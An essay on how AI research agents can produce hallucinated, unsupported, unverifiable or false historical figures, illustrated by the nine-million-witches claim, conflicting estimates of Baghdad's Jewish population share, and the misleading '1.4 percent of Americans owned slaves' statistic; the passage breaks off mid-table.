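# Unverified historical statistics in AI research agents: how they arise and how to catch them

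## What research agents do with historical figures, and the ways a figure can be wrong

A research agent is a language model that plans a search, uses tools to search the web and read pages over many steps, and writes a report with citations. The model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. AI companies sell such agents under the name "deep research". Users ask them about the past as well as the present, and the answer is often a number, such as the population of a city in 1900 or the share of it that belonged to a minority.

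A historical figure comes from a count or estimate that nobody can now repeat. The primary source is the record in which the people who produced the figure first wrote it down, such as a census table, a yearbook or a consular report. Any later text that repeats or interprets the figure is a secondary source, whether it is a scholarly book or a forum post. The provenance chain is the sequence of texts through which the figure passed from its primary source to the page the agent reads. An agent that starts from a web search normally finds the figure at the end of this chain, and nothing in the basic design forces it to trace the figure back to the primary source.

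Many historical figures are population shares, which divide a group's number (the numerator) by the total population (the denominator) for a stated place and date. Other rates work the same way. An error in the denominator distorts the result as much as an error in the numerator, and is harder to notice. Voltmer's encyclopedia article *Witch Hunts* puts executions for witchcraft at no more than 500 in England and at 1,000 in Scotland. Scotland's count is at least twice England's, but Scotland had less than a quarter of England's people, so its rate was more than eight times as high.

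### From the question to the cited sentence

In an invented example, a consul in the port of Marenza reported in 1904 that about 9,000 of the 36,000 inhabitants inside the walls were Greek, not counting the garrison. His figures give a Greek share of 25 percent, but this is one man's estimate for a single year, and it excludes soldiers and anyone living outside the walls. A user asks an agent what share of Marenza was Greek before the First World War.

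The agent first splits the question into smaller searches, perhaps one for the Greek population and one for the total. "Before the First World War" easily becomes "1914" because a query with a year in it is more specific. Splitting also means that the numerator and denominator can come from sources that don't match. If one search returns the consul's 9,000 and the other returns a 1914 total of 60,000 for the whole district, the division gives 15 percent. Both figures are genuine, but they describe different populations, so the 15 percent is not the Greek share of either one.

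The search engine then returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet of the sentence or two around the matching words. Consular reports from 1904 mostly survive as scans, often in another language, and they rank poorly against an encyclopedia entry or forum thread that shares the query's wording. The same few pages tend to recur across searches. A snippet may also show "25 percent Greek" but omit "inside the walls" from the sentence before, so an agent that takes the number from the snippet won't see that it covers only the area inside the walls.

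If the agent does open the page, software usually converts it to plain text and may cut it off if it is long. Footnotes end up far from the sentences they qualify, and tables can lose their headings. For example, the popular website Monstrous has a table of witch trials. In plain text, its row for the Holy Roman Empire reads "~100,000+" and then "~50,000+", with no labels to show which is the number of people tried and which is the number executed. A model that confuses the two will report double the table's death toll.

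A model can work with only so much text at once, so over a long search the agent replaces what it has read with short notes, which often omit caveats. "The consul put the Greeks at about 9,000" becomes "Greek pop. 9,000 (1904)", and after another round of condensing perhaps just "Marenza 25% Greek". The last note omits the date, presents an estimate as fact, and applies a figure for the walled town to the whole city.

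Finally, the model writes its report, drawing on its notes and on what it absorbed in training, and a reader cannot tell which parts came from which. It adds citations as it writes. A citation may lead to a page about Marenza that lacks the number, and auditors of agents' reports have measured how often this happens. The agent may also take the number from an encyclopedia and cite the consular report in the encyclopedia's footnote without having opened it, which makes a secondhand figure look firsthand.

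In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI errors, Shao (2025) argues that web access can improve a model's factual accuracy but does not end fabrication, because the model still writes by predicting words. Search also introduces errors. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary shown with search results, stated as fact that microscopic bees power computers, citing an April Fool's joke.

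### Four kinds of bad figure

Shao counts the bees as a hallucination, a word that in the commentary covers any plausible output with fabricated or inaccurate content. For somebody checking a number this is too broad. The bees came from a real page, and the cure for a copied error (look at where the page got it) does nothing for an invented one. It is more useful to keep four cases apart:

- A hallucinated figure is a number the model produced that appears in none of the sources it read or cited. Example: the agent writes that Marenza was 31 percent Greek, and no page it opened contains that number.
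- An unsupported figure is a number missing from the page cited for it. Example: the agent writes 25 percent and cites a history of Marenza's harbour that never mentions Greeks.
- An unverifiable figure does appear in sources, but nobody can trace it to a count or a documented estimate. Example: six travel sites give 40 percent for 1850, a year for which no count or estimate survives.
- A false figure conflicts with the best available record. Example: the agent writes that half of Marenza was Greek in 1904, when the consul's report gives a quarter.

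A correct number can also be described wrongly. If a sentence applies the walled town's 25 percent to the whole province, the fix is to change the wording and keep the number.

These cases overlap. A hallucinated figure can be true by luck, and an unsupported one is often true, with the proof on some other page. Citation support, meaning whether the cited page contains what the report claims it contains, is separate from truth. A false figure can have full citation support, and a checker that only compares the sentence with the cited page will pass it. An unverifiable figure, such as the 40 percent, might be correct, but there is no way to find out.

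The travel sites also illustrate circular reporting, in which several sources seem to confirm a claim but all depend on a single source. If five of six writers copied the sixth, their pages amount to one source, and an agent that grows more confident with each matching page is mistaking copies for independent confirmation.

### Nine million witches

The claim that Europe burned nine million witches went through nearly all of this before language models existed. The historian Behringer (1998), in *Neun Millionen Hexen*, traced it to Gottfried Christian Voigt, a lawyer who served the town of Quedlinburg in central Germany and ran its archive. In a 1784 essay, Voigt wanted to show how easily his enlightened age could slide back into superstition. He thought Voltaire's figure of 100,000 executions, then in circulation, was too low, and he calculated his own.

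He had found the files of 30 trials that ended in death sentences between 1569 and 1598. Supposing that some files had gone missing, he raised the 30 to 40. From there he needed three steps:

- 40 executions in 30 years make about 133 in a century.
- Quedlinburg had 11,000 to 12,000 inhabitants and Christian Europe, on his reckoning, 71 million. So 133 × 71,000,000 ÷ 11,000 = 858,454 executions per century.
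- Persecution had lasted eleven centuries, from about 600 to 1700. So 858,454 × 11 = 9,442,994.

Voigt's arithmetic is correct apart from some rounding, but his inputs are doubtful. If he had divided by 12,000 inhabitants, his own upper figure, his total would have been about 787,000 victims lower. If he had used only the 30 files he actually held, it would have been 7.1 million. Either change would alter the total by far more than the whole toll historians now estimate.

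Voigt's worst assumption was about time. He in effect treated one thirty-year episode as if it had happened almost 37 times. Behringer reports that local researchers have found no witch trial in Quedlinburg before 1569, that seventeenth-century trials no longer ended in death, and that 15 of the death sentences fell in 1570 alone. Counting the 30 deaths once and scaling them to 71 million people gives about 194,000. Even that is several times too high, because it assumes that places without a witch panic had the same death rate as a town that had one.

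The nine million is a false figure with a documented origin, but copying made both facts harder to see. In 1817 the Austrian jurist Johann Christian Graeff repeated the exact figure, 9,442,994, without naming Voigt, though he allowed that the calculation might be exaggerated. In 1869 the Viennese theologian Gustav Roskoff, who probably got the number from Graeff, rounded it to about nine million. I think the rounding mattered more than it seems to, because a reader who sees 9,442,994 wonders who computed it, while "about nine million" looks like a scholar's considered estimate. Later writers cited Roskoff and no longer mentioned Voigt's thirty files.

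Corrections did not stop Voigt's figure of about nine million dead from spreading. Heinrich Heppe, a Protestant theologian, knew where Roskoff's number came from and rejected the calculation, but still concluded that the dead probably numbered in the millions. Johannes Moser, a local historian, challenged Voigt's calculation on its own terms in 1894, but his work went unnoticed. In 1935 a pamphlet by the Nazi-era writer Friederike Müller-Reimerdes attributed nine to ten million dead women to the "latest calculations", which were by then 151 years old. In the 1970s and 1980s some authors tried to be moderate by assuming that the truth lay between about nine million and another estimate of 500,000, which treats Voigt's figure as a measurement with some error in it. The *Brockhaus* encyclopedia gave "millions of victims" in its 1988 entry on women, but its entry on witches a year later summarized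 the research competently.

Max Singer, a founder of the Hudson Institute (a US policy research organisation), called numbers of this type "mythical numbers" in 1971. *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (Tufte, 2006) reprints his article in full. Singer disputed the belief that heroin addicts in New York City stole two to five billion dollars' worth of property a year. People reached that number by multiplying 100,000 addicts by a habit of $30 a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, and then multiplying by about four, because dealers in stolen goods pay a quarter of the goods' value or less.

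Singer instead estimated how much was stolen in total. Shoplifters took at most about 1 percent of $15 billion in retail sales, or $150 million. Half a million burglaries at $200 each made $100 million, and 800,000 street robberies at a generous $100 each made $80 million. The reprinted article gives $8 million for the robberies, but this is a slip, and Singer's total of some $300 million fits the larger number better. A program copying the sentence would copy the error too. Even if addicts committed every one of these thefts, the popular estimate was about ten times too high. Singer's inputs were imprecise, but the gap was too large for that to change the conclusion.

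Singer concluded that wide use of an estimate, even by people who ought to know, is no evidence that it is roughly right. One of his footnotes shows how such a number can start. A US Senate committee of the early 1950s had heard estimates of $12 billion and $30 billion for the yearly take from illegal gambling, and settled on $20 billion as a balance between them. Thirteen years after Singer's article, Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, was still questioning the common estimates of heroin addiction and drug-related crime.

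Much better estimates now exist for the number of people executed as witches in Europe. Voltmer gives 30,000 to 60,000. Behringer sets a floor of about 30,000 and recommends 40,000 to 50,000 for reference works and classrooms. Dillinger (2019), in *Germany*, counts almost 25,000 in the German lands and calls that about half of the total, which is consistent with the other two estimates. These figures count only executions, so they leave out lynchings, which killed hundreds in the French Ardennes alone, and people who left prison broken by torture. A report that changes "30,000 to 60,000 executions" to "30,000 to 60,000 victims" loses the caveat that these other victims aren't counted.

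Two websites correctly reject Voigt's figure of nine million but get its history wrong, and an agent that cited either one would repeat the error. According to Monstrous, Voigt started from twenty cases over fifty years and extrapolated to 1,800 years of Christian history. Behringer, who quotes Voigt's essay at length, gives thirty cases, thirty years and eleven centuries. Arithmetic alone shows that the Monstrous version is wrong. Twenty cases in fifty years make 40 per century, which over eighteen centuries, with Voigt's own population figures, comes to about 4.6 million, half the number it is supposed to explain. Grimoire's *Witch Trials and the Burning Times*, an article for present-day practitioners of witchcraft, describes Voigt as a nineteenth-century feminist whose figure had no archival basis. Voigt died in 1791 and did use archival records, but he had no reason to think they were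 representative of a whole continent.

Scholars also make mistakes with figures. Roskoff seems to be the source of a claim that Quedlinburg burned 133 witches in one day, but 133 is Voigt's rate for an entire century. Behringer quotes a range of 50,000 to 100,000 executions from a book by the historian Merry Wiesner, and notes that another scholar quotes 40,000 to 100,000 from the same page. He also describes the nine million figure as confined to the German-speaking world, but both websites list the American suffragist Matilda Joslyn Gage among those who repeated it, and Grimoire places it in her 1893 book *Woman, Church, and State*. The websites are weaker sources than Behringer, but they may well be right here, and checking Gage's book would settle it. Behringer also searched editions of Voltaire's history of the age of Louis XIV for the 100,000 executions that Voigt set out to correct,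 and could not find the number there.

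## The Jewish share of Baghdad's population: one city, figures from 15 to 40 percent

Baghdad belonged to the Ottoman Empire until British troops took the city in March 1917. It had one of the largest Jewish communities in the Middle East, and nearly all of Iraq's Jews emigrated in the early 1950s. A web search for the Jewish share of the city's population in the early twentieth century turns up several answers. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, an online encyclopedia, Jews made up "nearly one-third" of the city at the community's peak, but the entry gives no year. Another common answer is "between a quarter and a third" for the whole first half of the century. The most precise answer comes from COJS's *1917 Ottoman Census*, a one-sentence page on an educational website about Jewish history. It reports that an Ottoman census in 1917 counted 80,000 Jews among 202,000 residents, or about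 40 percent.

An agent has some reason to prefer the 40 percent figure, because it comes with a date, an official source and a credit to *The New York Times*, while the two fractions have none of these. The evidence below doesn't show whether agents do prefer it, since all of it comes from web pages, books and archive scans rather than recorded AI answers.

### How a yearbook became a census

The page's source is a newspaper article, *In Israel, Iraqi Jews Reflect on Baghdad Heritage*, by Glanz and Garsh (2016). It is about Israelis of Iraqi descent who were taking a new interest in their families' culture, and it gives the population figure as background. The sentence about the census cites no document.

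An older text gives the same numbers but attributes them to a different source. *Baghdad once as Jewish as New York* (2006), a post on a blog about Jews from Muslim countries, credits *The Scribe*, a London magazine for Jews from Iraq. According to the post, a British publication of October 1921 quoted the city's population from "the last official yearbook of the Baghdad vilayet" (a vilayet was an Ottoman province). The yearbook listed 101,400 Arabs, Turks and other Muslims, 80,000 Jews, 12,000 Christians, 8,000 Kurds and 800 Persians, which add up to its total of 202,200.

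Both versions almost certainly go back to one table, because two separate counts would hardly both arrive at 80,000 Jews and a total so close to 202,000. The provenance chain, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, is this:

- An Ottoman provincial yearbook of unknown year had 80,000 Jews among 202,200 inhabitants.
- A British publication of October 1921, title unknown, quoted the yearbook.
- At least one later writer repeated the quotation, and the 2006 blog post preserves it.
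- In 2016 a newspaper article attributed 80,000 of 202,000 to an Ottoman census in 1917.
- COJS copied the sentence and made the census the title of a page.

Rounding 202,200 to 202,000 did no harm. The new label and the new date are more serious.

One version now online attributes the figures to a 1917 census in its text and to a 1917 yearbook in the heading of the table directly below. It also places the people in the sanjak of Baghdad, a division of the province that was larger than the city. It lists 88,000 Jews, which must be a typing error, because the groups then add up to 210,200 while the printed total is still 202,000. Its footnote links to the first page of *The Last Jews in Baghdad*, a memoir by the historian Nissim Rejwan, with a search for "80,000". COJS's sentence also quotes Rejwan, on how wealthy and educated the community was. Rejwan's memoir is therefore probably one of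 the sources that repeated the figures between 1921 and the newspaper, though confirming this would require checking the memoir.

Ottoman provincial yearbooks were official almanacs that listed a province's officials, schools and public buildings, and often its population. A compiler could take the population from a register, an older yearbook or somebody's estimate, so a yearbook figure is official, but the method behind it is unknown. "Census" implies that officials counted people, so whoever changed "yearbook" to "census" made the evidence sound better than it was, probably without meaning to.

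The 1917 date is even harder to defend. British troops entered Baghdad on 11 March, so the Ottomans would have had about ten weeks to take a census that year, in a city expecting an attack. Even the empire's population statistics for 1914 were adjusted from data collected in 1905 and 1906. My guess is that somebody knew the yearbook was the last one and that Ottoman rule ended in 1917, and combined the two facts to get the date.

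The Ottoman census of 1906–07, an actual count from these years, recorded 178,178 people in the entire province of Baghdad, 174,268 of them male. It listed 13,621 Jewish males and 94 Jewish females. The officials were plainly registering men, whom the state wanted for taxes and the army, and who therefore had good reason to avoid being counted. Doubling the number of Jewish males gives about 27,000 Jews in the province, about a third of the yearbook's figure for the city alone. So even if someone found a census behind the 80,000 figure, its method would need checking before anyone relied on it.

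Nobody in the chain names the British publication or gives the yearbook's year, and neither has been identified. The 80,000 figure can't be verified for now, because nobody who repeats it seems to have opened the book it is said to come from. A single library visit might be enough to check it.

### What other observers reported

The fullest prewar description of the city is by John Gordon Lorimer, an official in British India who compiled a geographical dictionary of the region for his government. *Gazetteer of the Persian Gulf* (Lorimer, 1908) put the city's population at about 140,000, including about 55,000 Jews, the largest group. The next page lists 38,500 Arabs (7,500 of them Bedouin staying temporarily), 30,000 "real or reputed" Turks, 8,000 native Christians, 5,500 Kurds and 5,000 Persians. These groups total 87,000, or 142,000 with the Jews. The Jewish share is 39.3 percent of Lorimer's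 stated total, or 38.7 percent of the sum of the groups.

So a share of about 40 percent doesn't depend on the yearbook. Lorimer reached it with 25,000 fewer Jews and some 60,000 fewer inhabitants.

The agreement between the two lists may not be confirmation, because the yearbook's figures exceed Lorimer's by nearly the same ratio for every group. It has 1.45 times as many Jews and Kurds, 1.48 times as many Arabs and Turks, and 1.5 times as many Christians. The city may have grown and every group with it, or Lorimer's informants and the yearbook's compiler may have started from the same local estimate and one of them scaled it, which would make this circular reporting. Without the yearbook, we can't tell which explanation is right, or even which list is older.

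The Persians are the exception to the pattern, with 800 in the yearbook and 5,000 in Lorimer. The Foreign Office's *Mesopotamia* (1919), a confidential handbook for British officials, gives a figure of several thousand. Either the yearbook is wrong here or its compiler counted most Persians among the "other Muslims". A reader can often learn something about an unfamiliar table's quality by checking its figures for groups that nobody was arguing about.

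Most other estimates from these years put the number of Jews lower than Lorimer does. Gat (1998), in *The Socio-Economic Patterns of Iraqi Jewry in the Twentieth Century*, describes a 1910 report by Harun Da'ud Shohet, a translator at the British consulate in Baghdad. Shohet put the number at about 35,000, based on an "adjusted census" that the authorities had made two years earlier. Gat notes that no record of a 1908 census remains. Another estimate was 50,000, and two Jewish organisations that ran or supported schools in the region reported 45,000. Gat estimates 40,000 to 50,000 for the eve of the First World War. The Foreign Office handbook gives "perhaps about 50,000".

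Secondary sources have cited Shohet's report imprecisely. According to the 2006 blog post, a British consular report of 1910 estimated the Jews at 45,000 to 50,000. If this is Shohet's report, the post omits the 35,000, the only figure in the report that could be called a count. The Jewish Virtual Library quotes Shohet's sentence ranking Baghdad's Jewish community second only to Salonica's in Turkey, but credits it to the British consul. The consul may well have signed and forwarded the report, but readers would assume he wrote it.

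The range of 45,000 to 50,000 also comes without a city total, so the Jewish share depends on which total is used. It is 32 to 36 percent of Lorimer's 140,000, but 22 to 25 percent of the yearbook's 202,200. As in the Marenza example, an agent that searched for the two numbers separately could get either result.

The US National Archives may have combined figures from two sources in a similar way. *Personal and Communal Life*, its page about Iraq's Jews, cites records from 1910 showing about 50,000 Jews in a city of just over 200,000, or nearly 25 percent. The 50,000 matches the top of the consular range, and "just over 200,000" fits the yearbook's 202,200 well. I don't know whether the archive combined them. If it did, it took the total population from the yearbook's table but did not use the number of Jews in the same table.

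The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is lower still. It puts the number of Jews at about 34,000 and cites estimates of the city's total population from 70,000 to 200,000 (the article is reproduced in Chest of Books' *Bagdad Baghdad Part 4*). Those totals would make the Jewish share anywhere from 17 to 49 percent. The *Britannica* suggests that the true total might be about halfway between the two estimates, an approach a US Senate committee later took with illegal gambling. Halfway is 135,000, which gives a Jewish share of 25 percent. The *Britannica* also states that Muslims made up more than two-thirds of the city. If that is right, Jews were less than a third, which contradicts Lorimer.

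The *Handbook of Mesopotamia* (1918), produced during the war by the British Naval Staff, Intelligence Department, warned that there were no exact population statistics for the region. It called the pre-war estimates "more or less rough guesses", usually too high and sometimes grossly so. It put the combined population of Basra and Baghdad provinces at about a million, compared with Lorimer's figure of about a million and a half. Lorimer's 39 percent for the Jewish share of the city's population would still hold if he overestimated Jews and everyone else by the same proportion, but not if his informants exaggerated one group more than another.

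After the war the British reported 87,488 Jews among 2,849,283 people in the whole country, and about 50,000 among 250,000 in the Baghdad district, or 20 percent. By the 1947 census the number of Jews in the city had grown to 77,417 (Goldstein, 2019, *Baghdadi Jewish networks in Hashemite Iraq*). Baghdad then had roughly half a million inhabitants, so the share was about 15 percent, though a total of 450,000 would make it 17 percent and one of 550,000 would make it 14. A more precise figure would require the census total for the same area as the 77,417.

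| Date | Who gave the figure | Area | Jews | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | French vice-consul, quoted in *Baghdad once as Jewish as New York* | province, but probably the city | 40,000 | 160,000 | 25% |
| 1908 | Lorimer | city | 55,000 | 140,000 | 39% |
| 1908 | Lorimer | district around the city | 55,000 | 150,000 | 37% |
| 1910 | Shohet, quoted in Gat | city | 35,000 | none | none |
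| 1910 | British consular report, quoted in *Baghdad once as Jewish as New York* | city | 45,000–50,000 | none | 22–36%, depending on the total used |
| 1910 | National Archives | city | 50,000 | just over 200,000 | just under 25% |
| 1911 | *Britannica*, copied by Chest of Books | city | 34,000 | 135,000 (midpoint) | 25% |
| Unknown, quoted in 1921 | Ottoman yearbook | city | 80,000 | 202,200 | 40% |
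| 1919 or 1920 | British figures, quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library | district | 50,000 | 250,000 | 20% |
| 1947 | Iraqi census, Jews as listed by Goldstein | city | 77,417 | roughly 500,000 | about 15% |

### City, district, province and country

Some of the spread in the table comes from differences in the area counted. Lorimer's figures isolate this effect because the author, the year and the count of 55,000 Jews stay the same. In a separate entry, Lorimer put the qadha of Baghdad, the administrative district that included the city and its surroundings, at 150,000 people. The wider area added people but no Jews to the count, so the Jewish share fell from 39 to 37 percent. It would have fallen further in a district with more countryside.

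This matters for the British figures, the lowest in the table before 1947, because their total of 250,000 is for a district. If nearly all of the district's 50,000 Jews lived in the city, they made up about 25 percent of a city of 200,000, or about a third of a city of 150,000. Gat treats the same 50,000 or so as residents of the city, and the Jewish Virtual Library's table of provinces gives 50,300 for Baghdad province. City, district and province can't all have had about the same number of Jews unless almost none lived outside the city. That may be close to the truth, but it is an assumption, and the estimate of the city's Jewish share depends on it.

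The label on the British figures deserves the same suspicion as the one on the yearbook. Gat calls them an official census of 1920. The Jewish Virtual Library dates them to 1919 in its text and to 1920 in its table. The table covers thirteen provinces, and six of the figures end in two zeros, including Baghdad's 50,300 and Amara's 3,000. In a real head count, about one number in a hundred would end that way. Officials evidently counted in some places and estimated in others, and Baghdad's figure looks like an estimate.

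Sometimes the label itself seems to be wrong. The French vice-consul's 1904 figures, 40,000 Jews among 160,000 people, are labeled as covering the whole province. Yet the Ottoman census of 1885 gave the province 850,000 people, and Lorimer gave the city alone 140,000, so a total of 160,000 is far more plausible for the city than for the province. The 1906–07 census did record only 178,178 people in the province, but nearly all of them were male, and only 13,715 were Jews. Somebody probably wrote "vilayet" (province) where the vice-consul meant the town. If the label is right, the 25 percent does not measure the Jewish share of the city.

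A percentage can also be wrong because it was calculated from the wrong denominator. The Jewish Virtual Library lists 25,000 Jews in Baghdad in 1889, "comprising 25% of the population", beside 100,000 Muslims and 5,000 Christians. But 25,000 is 25 percent of the Muslim population and only 19 percent of the three groups' total of 130,000. The other pairs of figures in the same survey give 27 percent for 1845, 22 percent for 1860 and 20 percent for the British count. None is close to the "nearly one-third" at the top of the page. That fraction may have a good source, but the page's own demographic figures don't support it.

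Descriptions in words cause similar problems. Lorimer wrote that Baghdad was "inhabited chiefly by Jews", and another passage of the *Handbook of Mesopotamia* states that they "seem to form the largest racial group". A model summarizing either phrase could easily write "majority Jewish", but by Lorimer's own figures 79,000 people, or 56 percent of the city, were Muslim. He divided the Muslims into Arabs, Turks, Kurds and Persians, and the Jews outnumbered each of these groups.

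The yearbook's figure of 80,000 Jews in Baghdad may be an estimate for all of Iraq that someone attached to the capital. The historian Haim Cohen, whom Gat cites, estimated that about 80,000 Jews lived in Iraq on the eve of the First World War, 50,000 of them in Baghdad and 30,000 in dozens of smaller communities. Two things count against this explanation. Cohen wrote long after 1921, so the mistake would have to come from an earlier estimate that happened to resemble his. And the yearbook's groups add up to 202,200 only with 80,000 Jews among them, so the mistake would have to be older than the table, or whoever drew up the table would have had to adjust the total to fit.

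The 80,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the country's totals even without that hypothesis. The British figures leave about 37,000 Jews outside Baghdad province. Adding 80,000 in the city would give Iraq some 117,000 Jews before or during the war, almost the same as the 118,000 in the 1947 census. The population would then have had to fall to 87,488 by 1920 and recover by 1947. The Ottoman army did conscript several thousand Iraqi Jews, many of whom never returned, but that is far fewer than the 30,000 needed to explain the drop. Either the yearbook's figure was much too high or the British missed a third of Baghdad's Jews. I think the yearbook is more likely to be wrong, but the British figure for Baghdad also looks like an estimate, and the matching 50,000 in the Foreign Office handbook may not be independent of it.

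Differences in date explain much of the remaining variation, since the city grew quickly and a share from 1947 is not evidence for 1908. But the figures are inconsistent even in date order. Goldstein lists 60,000 Jews in Baghdad in 1922 and 80,000 in 1934, while the Jewish Virtual Library's table has 42,799 in the whole province in 1932. The Naval Intelligence Division's *Iraq and the Persian Gulf* (1944) put 48 percent of the country's 88,000 Jews in Baghdad, or about 42,000, but the 1947 census found more than 77,000. An increase of four-fifths in three years would have required mass migration. The 1944 figure was probably a number from around 1932 presented as current.

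Sources report different figures even for the 1947 census. Gat gives 77,542 Jews for the city and Goldstein 77,417, a difference too small to matter. But the Jewish Virtual Library gives 76,825 for the whole province, which cannot have fewer Jews than its capital. At least two of these figures must come from different tabulations or cover different areas.

Goldstein calls the numbers in her list "at best estimates" and explains that they come from consular counts, travellers' diaries and, for communities abroad, self-reporting. An agent that searches only for the line about Baghdad may never see this warning. In a plain-text copy of that line, the marker for footnote 6 also runs into the number after it, so the 30,000 Jews listed for 1824 appear as 630,000. Most readers would notice that error, but they might not notice that 30,000 is doubtful too. The Jewish Virtual Library lists 1,500 Jewish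 families in the city in the same year, or about 7,500 people at five to a family.

### Working out the range

When both halves of a share are uncertain, the honest result is a range. To find its lower end, divide the smallest plausible numerator by the largest plausible denominator. To find its upper end, do the reverse. For Baghdad in the first two decades of the century, suppose that there were between 50,000 and 80,000 Jews in a total of 200,000 to 250,000:

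| | Total 200,000 | Total 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Jews | 25% | 20% |
| 80,000 Jews | 40% | 32% |

The range runs from 20 to 40 percent because moderate uncertainties in the two inputs multiply. The highest number of Jews is 1.6 times the lowest, and the highest total population is 1.25 times the lowest, so the highest share is twice the lowest (1.6 × 1.25 = 2).

This method assumes that any numerator can go with any denominator, which is often false. For example, dividing the yearbook's 80,000 Jews by Lorimer's total of 140,000, which is outside the range used here, gives 57 percent, a share no source supports. Lorimer's total already includes his own count of 55,000 Jews, so replacing that count with 80,000 also requires adding 25,000 to the total. With 87,000 other inhabitants, the share is 80,000 ÷ 167,000, or 48 percent. This figure still mixes two sources, but its total now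 includes all 80,000 Jews.

The same correction works in the other direction. The yearbook gives 80,000 Jews and 122,200 other residents, for a total of 202,200. Suppose it was right about the other residents, but there were really 50,000 Jews. The total then falls to 172,200, and the Jewish share is 29 percent. Dividing 50,000 by the old total would wrongly give 25 percent. Correcting the number of Jews changes the share somewhat less when the total is corrected too, because Jews are part of that total.

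The range also depends on which sources are used. Including Shohet's figure of 35,000 Jews would lower the bottom of the range to 14 percent. A range of 20 to 40 percent covers the sources that seem most useful, but the true share could lie outside it. The midpoint, 30 percent, is a good estimate only if errors on both sides are about equally likely, and nobody has shown that here.

Baghdad's Jewish community was large and important, despite the disagreement over its share of the population. Every estimate from the early twentieth century puts it in the tens of thousands, and both Lorimer and the naval handbook call it the largest group. According to the 2006 blog post, half of the 16 members of the chamber of commerce's administrative council were Jews, and soon after the war the British military governor fixed the daily slaughter in the eastern half of the city at 220 sheep for Jewish butchers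 and 160 for all the others. That order would make little sense if Jews were a small minority, but their 58 percent share of the sheep can't be read as a share of the population, because diet, income and neighbourhood all affect who buys mutton.

The 40 percent figure could also be right. The "1917 census" is a bad description of the yearbook, and the 80,000 is probably too high, but Lorimer's 39 percent rests on other numbers. A careful agent would say who produced each figure, for what area and when. It might write that Lorimer in 1908 estimated 55,000 Jews in a city of about 140,000, or 39 percent, and that British figures from about 1920 put 50,000 Jews in a district of 250,000, or 20 percent. If it included the 80,000, it would have to add that the number comes from an unidentified British publication quoting an Ottoman yearbook of unknown year.

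## "1.4 percent of Americans owned slaves": a census count over the wrong total

The number of American slaveholders is much less uncertain than the number of Jews in Baghdad. The 1860 census, the last before the Civil War, listed slaveholders by name, and the totals in circulation differ by less than 3 percent. But a percentage calculated from that count can still mislead if the writer divides by a population that doesn't fit the question.

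In August 2017, white nationalists marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, over plans to remove a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. Confederate-themed posts then spread on social media, including one signed "Proud Southern Deplorable" that read, "At the PEAK of slavery in 1860, only 1.4% of Americans owned slaves." Jacobson (2017), in *Viral post gets it wrong about extent of slavery in 1860*, rated the post False for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The historians he consulted preferred to count families or households in the states that allowed slavery, which gave 20 to 25 percent.

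"False" is too strong a verdict on the 1.4 percent figure. Jacobson never reproduced it. He calculated that 7.4 percent of all American families owned slaves and treated this as the statistic the post had got wrong, but the post didn't mention families. Two years later, Snopes' *Did Only 1.4 Percent of White Americans Own Slaves in 1860?* (2019) found that the figure probably came from dividing 393,975 slaveholders by 27,233,198 free people, which does give 1.4 percent.

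Snopes traced the statistic to a 2005 article in the magazine *Vice*, but it is older. *Dixie's Censored Subject* (Grooms, 1997), an article in the far-right magazine *The Barnes Review*, also got 1.4 percent, by dividing "fewer than 385,000" owners by nearly 27 million white people. Both articles included a figure for the South, 4.8 percent of southern whites in Grooms and 6 percent in *Vice*. The 2017 post left out the southern figure, which was the only hint that the national figure was low partly because it included the North.

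In an August 2025 CNN debate about the Trump administration's review of the Smithsonian museums, the fitness trainer Jillian Michaels said that "less than 2 percent of white Americans owned slaves" (The Black Wall Street Times, 2025). The host, Abby Phillip, called the statistic "incredibly misleading" because Americans who owned no slaves also benefited from slavery (Atlanta Black Star, 2025). Her objection is about who benefited, so it would apply to any percentage of owners. Michaels's arithmetic is correct, since 393,975 owners is about 1.5 percent of 27 million white Americans.

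### What the census counted

*IPUMS Full Count Datasets of Slaves and Slaveholders in the United States* (Hacker, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) describes the separate forms that census takers filled in for free and enslaved people in 1860. The free form listed each person by name. The slave form listed the holder's name and the age, sex and color of each enslaved person, but not the enslaved person's name. Statisticians had proposed a fuller form for 1850, with names and birthplaces, but southern congressmen cut it down because they feared the answers would help slavery's opponents.

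Listed slaveholders were usually, but not always, owners. Under the 1860 instructions, census takers were to enter the owner as "proprietor" and anyone else in charge as "employer". Hacker and colleagues also found overseers, guardians, estates and businesses among the holders. Some large holders had slaves in more than one county, and the census would have counted them once in each, according to RootsWeb's *Large Slaveholders of 1860*. People who rented slaves could be missing altogether. *An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census* (Chiswick and Robinson, 2025) quotes an estimate that about 7.5 percent of the enslaved workforce was on hire at any moment.

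The numbers needed to calculate the share of Americans who owned slaves are spread over several census volumes. The Census Bureau's *1860 Census* page for the agriculture volume lists the number of slaveholders and slaves after farm acreage, machinery, livestock and crops. Its page for the population volume lists free people, free "colored" people and slaves by county, but no slaveholders. An agent that checked only the population volume, the obvious place to look, would find the denominator but not the numerator. Neither page mentions a table of families. The family count probably comes from a third volume, *Statistics of the United States*, which the University of Virginia Library's *Index of 1860 Census Statistics* cites as a source for its tables.

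Most people therefore use a table that someone else has compiled. *1860 Census Population*, on a website about the Civil War, lists the number of people, families, slaveholders and slaves in each state, and Snopes took the same national totals from a similar site. These tables are secondary sources, and the first has a visible mistake. In eighteen rows, including New York and California, the free population exceeds the total population by exactly nine people.

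The table also omits the District of Columbia and several territories. Its total population is 31,183,582, while Jacobson gives the full census total as 31,443,321. Hacker and colleagues give 395,216 slaveholders, 1,241 more than the table, and the omitted places probably account for the difference. The fuller totals give the same shares, 1.3 percent of everybody and 1.4 percent of free people. The faulty total can still help show where a figure came from, because a page that gives the 1860 population as 31,183,582 almost certainly took it from one of these tables and not from the census volume.

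### One count, several shares

Dividing the same count of slaveholders by different totals gives very different results. All the totals below come from the state table. For the last three regional rows, the numerator is the number of slaveholders in that region: 393,967 in the fifteen slave states and 316,632 in the eleven states that seceded.

| Slaveholders divided by | Total | Share | Question it answers |
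|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the country | 31,183,582 | 1.3% | What share of all people, enslaved people included, held slaves? |
| All free people | 27,233,198 | 1.4% | What share of free people of any age, North or South, held slaves? |
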